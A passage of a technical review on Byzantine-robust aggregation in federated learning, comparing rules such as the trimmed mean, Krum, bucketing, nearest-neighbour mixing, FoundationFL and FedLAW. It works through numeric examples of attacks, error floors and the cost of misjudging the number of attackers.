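A rule's score depends heavily on which attacks the experimenters choose. González and colleagues built ByzFL partly because most groups had tested their defences with their own code, threat models and measures. The library contains ten robust rules, including Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, both medians and centred clipping. It tests a rule against every attack the user lists, records the model's highest test accuracy under each, and reports the lowest of these figures.

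Their example shows why the worst case matters. Ten honest participants with very different data trained alongside two Byzantine ones, and the server used the trimmed mean after two preliminary steps that reduce the spread of the updates. The model did well under the optimised version of the attack from *A Little Is Enough* but did worse under the two other attacks, so a paper that tested only the first attack could have reported a success.

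The measure can still overstate a rule's robustness. It takes the best accuracy at any point in training, so a model that peaks early and then collapses scores as well as one that stays accurate. A real server would need clean test data to identify that peak. The optimised attacks also maximise the error of a single round, which may not do the most harm over a thousand rounds. A rule's worst score in ByzFL is therefore an upper limit on how well it would perform against a determined attacker.

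Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, answer their own question with no. They argue that attackers and defenders are caught in an arms race of ever more complex rules, many of which assume that the server has clean data. Their alternative, FoundationFL, keeps the trimmed mean or the median and changes the list of updates that goes into it:

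1. For each parameter, the server notes the largest and the smallest value received. These form two extreme vectors.
2. It measures each update's distance from both and takes the smaller distance as the update's score.
3. It selects the update with the highest score, the one furthest from the extremes, and adds several copies of it to the list.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to the longer list.

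When both colluders send 0.8, the extremes are 0.8 and 1.3, and 1.0 has the highest score. If the server adds three copies of 1.0, the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the median is exactly 1.0. The copies make the list less varied, which Fang and colleagues see as the main advantage. But the copies add no new information about the honest mean, so the result depends on copying a good update.

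Fang and colleagues compared FoundationFL with ten other rules on six data sets under twelve attacks, and report that it clearly outperformed existing defences. They also prove that, under assumptions they describe as mild, the model converges with high probability to the one that training without an attack would have produced. In their threat model, the attacker knows the rule and all the participants' updates but not the synthetic updates.

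Colluders can exploit the selection step by setting the extremes, a weakness similar to the flaw Krum was designed to fix. Suppose one of the two colluders sends 100 and the other sends 50.4. The extremes are then 0.8 and 100, and the server copies 50.4 because it lies exactly halfway between them. With three copies, half of the ten values are false. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 is then 25.75, compared with 1.1 without the synthetic updates. The attack works with any number of parameters, and the colluders don't need to see the copies. Heavier trimming helps only if honest values remain in the majority, which limits the server to fewer than n − 2f copies, so at most two here.

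## Honest participants whose data differ

A rule that discards updates far from the rest also discards unusual honest updates. Suppose all seven participants are honest hospitals, but two treat children and the other five treat adults, so their data differ. The seven send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3, 3 and 3, so the server should find an average of 11/7, or about 1.57. With f̂ = 2, the trimmed mean returns 1.1 and Krum returns 0.9. Both rules would return the same values if the two children's hospitals had each sent 30 or 3,000 instead of 3.

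Researchers call differences between honest participants' data heterogeneity. A server that holds all the training data can avoid these differences by shuffling the data before distributing it, but in federated learning the server can't do this because it doesn't hold the data.

### Accuracy lost without an attacker

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) also made each MNIST digit about half as common as the one before, but sorted the images by digit instead of shuffling them, so about half of the roughly twenty honest participants held only the most common digit. In a second test, all digits were equally common, and five of 25 participants carried out an attack called mimic. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

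| | No attackers | Mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |

When all participants drew from the same data, every method reached at least 97% accuracy in the first test and 90% in the second. The three most common digits made up about seven eighths of the images in the first test, so a model can reach more than 80% accuracy while ignoring the other seven digits. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that Krum and the medians learned only the two or three largest classes. Larger batches fix a similar failure when the data are shuffled, but they don't help here because a larger batch from a participant who has images of only one digit still contains only that digit.

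In the mimic attack, all colluders copy the same honest participant in every round. They first observe the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which the updates vary most, and choose a participant far out in that direction. A filter can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The two colluders who sent 0.8 in the earlier example also copied an honest participant, but only for one round. Over many rounds, the copied participant's errors mostly cancel out if all participants have similar data, but keep pointing the same way if its data are unusual.

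Centred clipping does well in both tests because even a shortened update keeps some influence. However, the server has to choose a maximum length suited to the spread of the honest updates, and it doesn't know that spread.

### Why the updates cannot settle the question

In the hospital example, the server should return the mean of the honest participants' numbers. That mean is 1.57 if all seven participants are honest, 1.0 if the two 3s are false, and 1.86 if 0.8 and 0.9 are false. Any rule has to give the same answer in all three cases, so it is off by at least 0.43 in at least one of them.

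Keeping a history of each participant's updates doesn't distinguish an honest participant with unusual data from a colluder, because both deviate in the same direction every round. A Byzantine participant could even invent a data set and follow the training procedure exactly, and its messages would be the same as those of an honest participant who held that data.

Momentum has the same limitation. Allouah and colleagues bound the average squared distance between the honest participants' momentum vectors and their mean by

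3 · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + 1/(n − f)) · σ² + 3G²

where σ² is the noise from sampling and G², as before, limits the variation that comes from different data. With β = 0.99, the factor in front of σ² is about 0.015, but 3G² doesn't change.

### The floor on the final error

This ambiguity limits how good the finished model can be. Suppose the model has one weight x, and participant i has the loss ½(x − cᵢ)², where cᵢ is the value of x that fits its data best. Five participants report a cᵢ of 0 and two report 1. If the two are Byzantine, the honest participants' average loss has the gradient x. If they are honest and two of the five are Byzantine, the gradient is x − 0.4. The best compromise is x = 0.2, where the squared gradient is 0.04 in both cases. Any other x makes it larger in one of them.

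In the second case the honest gradients have a variance of 0.24, so the remaining squared gradient is one sixth of that. The general form of this argument, which Allouah and colleagues adapted from Karimireddy and colleagues, shows that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

With a hundred participants, this floor is 0.03G² if ten are Byzantine and 0.5G² if forty are. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds or the batch size. The upper limit from the first section, 4κG², has the same form. Even for a rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), this limit is sixteen times the floor, so the theory leaves a wide range for the remaining error.

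Karimireddy and colleagues call the result "a very strong negative result" but also describe a way around it. The floor rests on the assumption that honest gradients can still differ by G² at the end of training. A model with enough parameters may fit every participant's data at once, in which case all honest gradients shrink to zero together. Their condition for this case is that the variance of the honest gradients is at most B² times the squared length of their average. Training can then reach a gradient of zero if B² < 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and c is a constant that depends on the rule. With δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the honest gradients may differ from their average by about 41% of its length.

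Their measurements on MNIST agree with this, since B² fell as they enlarged the network. But the condition can't hold if participants disagree about the right answer. If two hospitals give different diagnoses for the same scan, no model can fit both perfectly, however large it is.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues try to get close to the floor by adding a step, nearest-neighbour mixing, before the aggregation rule. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f̂ updates nearest to it, including itself. It then applies an ordinary rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the n averages. Finding the neighbours takes time proportional to n²d, as in Krum.

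In the original attack example, with two false 10s, the five updates nearest to each honest update, including itself, are the five honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest update with their average, 1.0. Mixing averages each 10 with the other 10, the 1.3 and both 1.0s, which gives 4.66. The trimmed mean of the new list is exactly 1.0, compared with 1.1 without mixing.

In the hospital example, the first five updates again become 1.0, and the two 3s become 1.86. The trimmed mean is again 1.0. Without mixing, the trimmed mean is 1.1, which is closer to the true mean of 1.57, so mixing slightly increases the error here.

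Mixing helps a minority only if it has more than f̂ members. If it has f̂ or fewer, there are enough other participants to fill every majority member's neighbourhood without it. Suppose three honest participants send −1, four send 1, and f̂ is still 2. The median and Krum both return 1, although the mean is 0.14. Mixing changes the −1s to −0.2 and the 1s to 0.6, because neither group is large enough to fill a neighbourhood of five. The median and Krum then return 0.6.

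The proof uses a similar count. An honest update's n − f nearest updates and the n − f honest updates are two groups of equal size, which differ in at most f members. Any false update in the neighbourhood has displaced an honest one at least as far away, so the attacker can't shift the average much. Allouah and colleagues show that the mixed honest updates have a mean squared distance from the honest mean of at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. If a rule has a robustness coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

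8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

The table applies this formula to their bounds for a hundred participants.

| Upper bound on κ | f = 1 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either median | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Mixing, then either median | 0.41 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Minimum for any rule | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.125 |

Mixing certainly improves the medians' κ at f = 1, because without mixing it is at least 0.98 on one known input. At f = 10, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement for the medians, and it never guarantees one for the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the trimmed mean already has a κ of the right order, and they suspect that only an average-case analysis would explain why mixing helps it in practice.

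The combined method is called optimal because its error limit shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the floor does, but the limit's constant is much larger. With one Byzantine participant in a hundred, the limit for mixing and a median is about 1.6G², more than six hundred times the floor.

### Experiments with mixing

Allouah and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine. They distributed the digits very unevenly among the participants and used momentum with β = 0.9. They tested each combination against five attacks: the small coordinated error, the reversed gradient from *Fall of Empires*, swapped labels, a plain sign flip and mimic. For each combination, the table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, in per cent, under its most damaging attack. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0%. Bucketing is the rival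 method described below.

| | Rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing raised the worst result for every rule, and by more than 50 percentage points for three of them. But under the small coordinated error, it lowered the geometric median's result from 92.0% to 81.3%. Even the best combination in the table fell about 19 points short of training without an attack, although the server knew that exactly four participants were Byzantine.

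On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine participants out of 17, mixing again did much better than bucketing against the small coordinated error. Swapping labels was a weaker attack, and all the methods withstood it. When the participants' data were fairly similar, training with mixing under this attack was almost as fast as plain averaging with no attack.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Random groups mix majority and minority data, so their averages differ less than the individual updates do. On average, the squared distance between the averages of two honest groups is s times smaller than between two honest updates.

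Suppose the server randomly divides the seven hospital updates into three pairs, with one left over, and draws (0.8, 3), (0.9, 1.0), (1.0, 3) and 1.3. The group averages are 1.9, 0.95, 2.0 and 1.3. Their median, halfway between the middle two, is 1.6, close to the true mean of 1.57. With probability 1/7, the two 3s fall into the same pair, and the median is then at most 1.15.

If two false 10s replace the 3s in the same draw, the averages are 5.4, 0.95, 5.5 and 1.3, and the median is 3.35. The two attackers control half of the four groups and can push the median as high as they like by sending larger numbers. Grouping therefore gives the minority more influence but removes the protection against two attackers.

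Splitting n participants into groups of s gives about n/s groups, and f Byzantine participants can corrupt f of them. The share of corrupted groups can therefore be s times the share of Byzantine participants, and honest groups keep their majority only if f is less than half the number of groups. With a hundred participants, the maximum number of Byzantine participants falls from 49 to 24 with groups of two and to 12 with groups of four.

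Karimireddy and colleagues found that buckets of two were usually enough. In their test without attackers, bucketing raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%, the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3% and Krum's from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum's reached only 53.2%. In a separate test with 53 participants, centred clipping with buckets of two still worked when almost a quarter of the participants were Byzantine.

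These results look much better than those in the table above. Part of the reason may be the number of groups. With 25 participants in pairs, five attackers can corrupt five of 13 groups. With 17 participants, four attackers can corrupt four of nine, which is close to half. A trimmed mean that discards four values at each end then keeps only the middle one, so the trimmed mean and the median have identical scores with bucketing. Allouah and colleagues also tuned the size of two of their attacks.

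They also object that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over the random draws. If a draw groups identical updates together, the averages are as far apart as the updates were. Mixing involves no random draw, so its guarantee holds in every round.

### Similarity tests and learned weights

Krum and mixing reward updates for being close to others, which colluders can exploit by sending identical updates. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, instead treat extreme closeness as suspicious. For each participant, their rule multiplies two scores:

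- The proximity score is 1 divided by the sum of squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the f̂ − 1 nearest and the f̂ farthest.
- The dissimilarity score covers the update and its f̂ − 1 nearest neighbours. It is their standard deviation divided by the length of their average.

The server drops the f̂ participants with the lowest products and averages the rest, using the products as weights.

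In the attack example, each false 10 has an identical neighbour, so its dissimilarity score is zero and the rule ignores it. The rule ignores the two hospitals that sent 3 for the same reason, and the output is close to 1.0 in both examples. It also ignores the two honest 1.0s because they are identical, though honest updates in a large model would almost never be.

The second score also makes a new attack possible. If f̂ − 1 colluders copy an honest participant's update exactly, that participant's dissimilarity score falls to zero and it loses its influence. The copies lose theirs too, but the attack could remove the only participant with a certain kind of data.

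Ergisi and colleagues tested their rule with 10 to 100 participants, 10% to 30% of them Byzantine, on CIFAR-10 with very uneven classes and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. They report that the rule kept the model useful in settings where established rules failed, and that its worst case was better than theirs in other settings. The rule relies heavily on the assumed bound, which determines the scores and how many participants the rule drops.

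Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object to a different feature of earlier methods. After removing suspects, these usually give everyone who remains the same weight, even if some classes are now rare. Their method, FedLAW, learns a weight aᵢ for each participant along with the model x, by minimising

a₁L₁(x) + … + aₙLₙ(x)

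where Lᵢ is participant i's loss. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a fixed cap, and only a fixed number may be above zero. If that number is n − f̂ and the cap is 1/(n − f̂), the server has to exclude exactly f̂ participants and weight the rest equally. A higher cap allows unequal weights.

Each step takes two exchanges. The participants send gradients, the server uses them to compute a trial model, and the participants return their losses and gradients for that model. The server then raises the weights of participants whose gradients agree with the weighted average and lowers the weights of participants who report high losses. Parsa and colleagues say that faster progress per step can make up for most or all of the extra communication.

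Minimising the weighted loss favours participants whose data are easy to fit together, which can work against the aim of covering rare classes. In the hospital example, let participant i's loss be ½(x − vᵢ)², where vᵢ is its number from the list. With five equal weights, the weighted loss is smallest if the server excludes the two 3s and sets x to 1.0. Raising the cap to one third still excludes them, because the weighted loss is then smallest with all the weight on 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0.

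Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW against five attacks on two data sets, including a case with 200 participants whose data differed strongly and 40% of whom were malicious. They report that FedLAW consistently did better than earlier methods, most clearly when there were many attackers and the data differed strongly. They also prove that training under attack converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

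The extra information FedLAW collects doesn't remove the error floor. Karimireddy and colleagues proved their lower bound for any algorithm with access to every participant's loss function, and a Byzantine participant can report losses for invented data as consistently as an honest one reports losses for real data.

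## When the assumed number is wrong

Most of the guarantees above assume f̂ = f, but a server's operator doesn't know f. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* that one can only roughly estimate an upper bound on f, and the trimmed mean in their study takes such an estimate as input. Chen and colleagues worked out the consequences for every combination of f̂ and f below n/2.

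### A guess that is too low

Suppose the server in the seven-number example sets f̂ = 1 although two participants are Byzantine. The trimmed mean then discards 0.8 and only one of the two 10s. It averages 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and the other 10, and returns 2.84, compared with 1.1 for f̂ = 2. If both Byzantine participants send 1,000 instead, the output is about 201.

Chen and colleagues prove the general case with a simpler input, in which all n − f honest participants send 0 and the f Byzantine ones send 1. The trimmed mean returns (f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂), which is above zero whenever f̂ < f. The honest updates have no variance, so a rule with a finite robustness coefficient κ must return 0.

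Their theorem shows that some rules fail in this way, and a few others tolerate a small underestimate. With f̂ = 1, Krum's score counts four neighbours. Each honest update in the example still has four honest others, so the 10s don't enter the honest scores, and Krum returns 1.0. A larger underestimate can make Krum fail too. Suppose six of nine participants are honest and send 0, the other three send 20, 90 and 90, and f̂ = 0. Each score now counts seven of the eight other updates. The zeros score 8,500 and the 20 scores 7,300, so Krum returns 20, and multiplying the three false numbers by any factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Multi-Krum with m = n − f̂ fails even in the seven-number example, because with f̂ = 1 it averages six updates, including at least one 10.

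The damage can also build up over training. Chen and colleagues give every honest participant the same loss, ½w², so all of them agree that the weight w should be 0. In round t, each Byzantine participant uploads a number larger than n times the honest result, plus t. If the trimmed mean leaves even one such number in, the weight after that round is at least

t · (f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂)

For seven participants with f = 2 and f̂ = 1, this is t/5, so after a thousand rounds the weight is about 200 or more. The result holds for any starting point and any constant learning rate. The honest participants have identical data and no noise, so neither of the problems in the last two sections contributes. An operator would probably notice a weight growing like this, but that wouldn't reveal which participants to exclude.

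### A guess that is too high

If f̂ is larger than f, the guarantee for f̂ still holds. Any group of n − f participants contains many smaller groups of n − f̂, and the rule's output must be close to the mean of each. Averaging over the smaller groups shows that the same κ is valid for the larger group.

The cost comes from having to treat f̂ participants as possible liars. As in the first section's proof, suppose n − f̂ participants send 0 and f̂ send 1. A rule with a finite κ at f̂ has to return 0, in case those at 0 are all the honest ones. But only f participants are really Byzantine, and they may all be among those at 0. The honest participants are then the f̂ at 1 and n − f − f̂ of those at 0, which gives

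- an honest mean of f̂/(n − f), and so a squared error of f̂²/(n − f)²;
- an honest variance of f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)².

Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With f̂ = f, this is the limit f/(n − 2f) from the first section. For twenty participants, it takes these values:

| Assumed bound f̂ | No Byzantine participants | Four Byzantine participants |
|---|---|---|
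| 0 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.11 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.29 |

A server that always assumes the maximum of nine therefore accepts a limit almost four times as high as necessary when four participants are Byzantine. When nobody is Byzantine, it gives up the exact answer that a plain average would give.

With no Byzantine participants, the trimmed mean reaches this limit exactly, a result Chen and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Yang, Shi and Li. The same paper gives the coordinate-wise median a κ of 0.82 for twenty participants. This matches the value in the last row of the table, as expected, because the median always discards as much as possible.

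For other values of f, Chen and colleagues prove that Krum preceded by nearest-neighbour mixing has a κ of at most 84f̂/(n − f − f̂). This bound has the same form as the lower limit, so no rule can improve how the error grows with f̂, but there is a lot of room to improve the constant of 84.

The same pattern holds for the whole of training. In their example, f̂ participants have losses that are smallest at −1 and the rest have losses that are smallest at 0. The Byzantine participants follow the procedure faithfully. A rule configured for f̂ must still side with the n − f̂ participants who agree, so the model settles at 0, although the best compromise for the honest participants lies at −f̂/(n − f). The squared gradient that remains is

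f̂/(n − f − f̂) · G²

where G² again limits the variation among honest gradients. Only badly chosen learning rates avoid this outcome, and they do no better. At f̂ = f, this is four times the floor in the previous section, which applied to every algorithm. The reason is that a rule with a finite κ cannot compromise when n − f̂ updates are identical. In the earlier example with five participants at 0 and two at 1, the best compromise was 0.2, but such a rule must go to 0.

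Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the squared gradient, averaged over T rounds. It has a term that shrinks as T^(−2/3) and a permanent term of 90κG². With the κ of mixing and Krum, the permanent term is 7,560 times the lower limit. The theory therefore shows how the error grows with f̂ but limits its size only loosely, so the size has to be measured in experiments.

### What a wrong guess costs on CIFAR-10

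Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 equally among 16 participants and trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, with the trimmed mean. They tried every f̂ from 0 to 7, with either no Byzantine participants or four, who uploaded random numbers. The table gives some of the test accuracies in per cent. Random guessing would score 10%.

| f̂ | No Byzantine, very uneven data | No Byzantine, fairly even data | Four Byzantine, very uneven data | Four Byzantine, fairly even data |
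|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four Byzantine participants, performance fell by between 43 and 50 percentage points when the assumed number was one too low, and by less than five when it was one too high.

The setting f̂ = 3 probably did slightly better than chance on the fairly even data because the attack was crude. Large random numbers are about equally likely to be positive or negative, so a trimmed mean that removes three values at each end removes all four false ones unless they have the same sign, which happens for about one parameter in eight. A deliberate attacker would give all four the same sign every time, so the experiment probably understates the harm of a low guess.

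The accuracy lost by assuming too many attackers depends mostly on how much the participants' data differ. When the rule assumed four attackers and there were none, accuracy fell by 17 points on very uneven data and by about two on fairly even data. With f̂ = 7, the rule averages two values per parameter, and accuracy on the uneven data was practically the same with four Byzantine participants as with none, so the trimming itself caused nearly all the loss at that setting. Some neighbouring results differ by a fraction of a point in the unexpected direction, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

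Researchers disagree about how to set f̂. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the overestimate as small as possible. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) studies two rules that limit the influence of distant updates. It finds the same pattern, with coefficients that grow with f̂ and possible divergence when f̂ is too low, but suggests setting f̂ to the largest number the rule can withstand. The CIFAR-10 results support this suggestion when participants hold similar data, because overestimating then reduces accuracy only slightly. The loss is much larger with very uneven data, where raising f̂ from 4 to 7 lowered accuracy by 11 points even with four real attackers.

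A wrong guess doesn't always matter this much. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of the data points in simulations and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators, including the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, performed almost the same across that range. Only one clearly got worse when the assumed share was too low.

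Some of the filters perform steadily despite a low guess because they keep removing points until the data pass a test. Setting them for less corruption makes them remove fewer points at a time, but they still repeat the process until the test is passed. The trimmed mean has no such test. When set for 1% corruption, it must average in most of the false points, so its steady performance suggests that those points were not very far from the others. The simulations therefore don't contradict the theorem about low guesses, which concerns the worst possible attack.

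### Rounds that exceed a bound the population meets

In federated learning, only some participants usually take part in each round. Phones may be switched off, satellites may be out of range, or the server may select a sample to save time. The rule's guarantee depends on the participants in the current round, and their Byzantine share can be much higher than that of the whole pool.

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often this happens. If F of the M participants in the pool are Byzantine and n take part at random, the probability that exactly i of the n are Byzantine is

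C(F, i) · C(M − F, n − i) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are Byzantine and each round uses ten. The table shows how the choice of f̂ works out. Its last column gives the lower limit on κ in an ordinary round with one Byzantine participant.

| f̂ for a round of ten | Rounds with more than f̂ Byzantine | At least one such round in 100 | Lower limit on κ |
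|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | practically certain | 0.13 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 99.8% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.82% | 56% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 6.5% | 0.80 |

Setting f̂ to 1 matches the pool's 10% share of dishonest participants, but more than a quarter of rounds include more than one, so the server needs a margin. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses a sufficient condition on the number of participants sampled per round. According to Chen and colleagues, its guarantee requires the assumed share in the sample to be strictly higher than the true share in the pool.

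The original Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants, so it can't use an f̂ above 3 in a round of ten. In 0.82% of rounds, the sample includes more than three Byzantine participants and Krum's condition fails. Doubling the sample to twenty raises the limit to eight, and the chance of drawing nine or more of the ten Byzantine participants is less than one in a million. With 23 participants in every round, the limit is ten, so the condition can't fail in this pool.

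When the condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but training may continue normally. Most of the 0.82% are rounds with exactly four Byzantine participants. With f̂ = 3, each update's score counts five neighbours, and each of the six honest updates still has five honest others. A false update has at most three colluders among its five neighbours, so it must still be close to at least two honest updates for Krum to select it. Colluders can move the weights as far as they like only when five or more of the ten participants are Byzantine. This happens in about 0.07% of rounds, but even one such round could be serious.

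Maric and Abbas call a round exposed if its participants violate the rule's condition, but note that the outcome also depends on the attack, the honest updates and the state of the model. In one simulation, 30 of 200 participants were Byzantine and sent reversed updates over 300 rounds, while the server used the coordinate-wise median. When each participant joined a round with a probability of 30%, the squared distance from the correct weights fell below 0.001. With a probability of 3%, or about six participants per round, it levelled off near 0.01 and fluctuated, so training was less accurate but had not collapsed.

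They counted rounds as exposed once about a third of the participants were Byzantine, which is a stricter threshold than the median requires. By their formula, at least half of the participants were Byzantine in only about 5% of rounds in the sparse case. The simulation also measured the distance to a known solution and did not train a neural network, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a real model would lose.

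Skipping every round with fewer than eight participants removed the sudden errors in this simulation but slowed training considerably. Storing updates until eight had arrived also avoided the errors, and training was almost as fast as with no protection. In a real system, some of the stored updates would come from older versions of the model. A group of eight can still contain four Byzantine participants by chance, though Byzantine participants are less likely to make up half of a group of eight than half of a smaller group.

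A violation that is unlikely in any one round becomes likely over many rounds. With f̂ = 3 in the example, at least one violation is about 56% likely over 100 rounds and almost certain over 1,000. These figures assume that each round is an independent draw. Maric and Abbas point out that satellite orbits, weather and schedules can make the same participants appear together repeatedly, so the formula may not apply to such systems.

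A larger problem is that Byzantine participants can choose when to appear. If honest participants take part with probability p and Byzantine ones with probability q, the Byzantine share of those present is approximately

Fq / (Fq + (M − F)p)

Suppose 90 honest phones are each available one round in ten, while ten Byzantine machines are always available. A typical round then has nine honest participants and ten Byzantine ones, so the Byzantine machines have a majority even though they are only a tenth of the pool. The attackers could also watch past rounds and join only when few others are likely to be present. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the influence of anyone who participates far more often than expected. A server that selects participants itself has more control, but only if most of those it selects are available.

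### One participant, one identity

All these calculations use the number of participants, but a server can count only the identities that connect to it. If identities are free to create, one attacker can register many of them, which is known as a Sybil attack. A single computer can send updates for all of them, and it doesn't have to train a model to produce those updates.

If the two attackers in the seven-number example register three more identities, half of the ten participants are Byzantine, and no aggregation rule can offer a guarantee. Expressing the assumed bound as a percentage doesn't help, because fake identities also raise the actual percentage of Byzantine participants. With a hundred honest participants, an attacker needs a hundred identities to reach half. Recruiting another hundred honest participants doubles that number, but the attacker can easily register a hundred more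 identities.

Filtering out identical updates doesn't solve this problem either, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy or compute each identity's updates from a slightly different invented data set.

An assumed bound therefore has to be based on something difficult to duplicate, such as a contract with a known hospital, a verified account or a device with a hardware key. In a closed group of hospitals, f̂ = 2 can mean that at most two institutions will be compromised. In a network open to anyone, f̂ is meaningful only if the admission procedure makes each identity difficult to obtain. A later section describes one way to do this for new peers.

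Even participants with verified identities may not fail independently. If sixty of a hundred participants run the same software, one bug can make all sixty Byzantine at once. An operator who estimates f̂ from the failure rate of individual machines would miss this possibility.

### Estimating the bound from the updates

Since a wrong f̂ is costly, it would help to work out the right one from the data. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) show how to do this for a single estimate, provided that the server knows how large the error can be for each assumed bound. Their procedure is as follows:

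1. Run the rule once for every candidate f̂ and note each output together with its error limit.
2. Starting with the smallest f̂, compare its output with the output for every larger f̂. The distance between two outputs must not exceed the sum of their error limits.
3. Choose the smallest f̂ that passes all these comparisons and return its output.

For example, if the server is given the standard deviation of the honest updates, 0.167, the earlier upper bounds on κ for the trimmed mean give the seven numbers with two false 10s the following error limits.

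| f̂ | Output | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

The outputs for f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 1 differ by 0.73, which is more than 0.20, so the server rejects f̂ = 0. It also rejects f̂ = 1, because the outputs for f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 2, 2.84 and 1.10, differ by 1.74, which is more than the sum of their limits, 0.63. The output for f̂ = 2 passes, so the server returns 1.10 without being given the actual number of Byzantine participants, which is two.

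The final error is at most three times the error limit for the true number of dishonest participants. The true number always passes the test, because its output and the outputs for every larger f̂ are within their respective limits of the correct answer. The chosen f̂ is therefore no larger than the true number. The outputs for these two numbers differ by at most twice the true number's limit, and the true number's output is within that limit of the correct answer. Jain and colleagues also describe a version with a factor of two and prove that no method of combining the outputs can guarantee a smaller factor. That version requires finding a point within the error limits of several outputs at once, which can be difficult in many dimensions.

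The method depends on knowing how much honest updates differ. If the server uses a standard deviation of 1.67 for them, ten times the real value, all the limits are ten times as large. Every comparison for f̂ = 0 then succeeds, and the server returns 3.57.

Jain and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. Suppose honest values are always 0 and an attacker changes a tenth of them to 21. Now suppose there is no attacker, but a tenth of the honest values are 21, so their mean is 2.1. The data look the same in both cases, which was also the problem in the hospital example. An estimator therefore can't always come within 1 of the correct mean, because it would have to return at most 1 in the first case and at least 1.1 in the second.

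A server can replace an assumption about the number of attackers with one about the spread of honest updates. In training, the spread changes as the model improves and depends on data the server can't see, so it may be no easier to know than the number of attackers. Jain and colleagues study only single estimates and leave gradient descent as an extension.

### Replacing the count with trusted data

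If the server holds some data that it trusts, it can test whether an update improves the model instead of comparing it with the other updates, so an honest majority is no longer essential. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) builds on earlier defences of this kind. Its method does not use f̂ and assumes only that at least one participant is honest in every round.

The server keeps a small trial set. For each update, it takes a trial step and measures how much the loss on this set falls. If the loss doesn't fall, the server ignores the update for that round. It weights the other updates based on how much they lower the loss, and averages each weight with the participant's weights from earlier rounds so that an honest participant doesn't lose all its influence after one noisy update.

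Suppose the current weight in the seven-number example is 1, the trial loss is ½w² and the learning rate is 0.5. An honest update of 1.0 moves the weight to 0.5 and lowers the loss. A false 10 moves it to −4 and raises the loss, so the server ignores it. The combined update is about 1.02 if we leave out the weights from earlier rounds. If all but one of the participants sent 10, the server would still ignore the false updates and use the honest one.

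The method can also keep unusual honest updates that a distance-based rule would discard. If the hospitals' 3s replace the two false 10s, each 3 moves the weight to −0.5 and lowers the trial loss. The combined update is then about 1.59, close to the true mean of 1.57. But if the two hospitals sent 5s, their trial steps would raise the loss and the server would ignore them.

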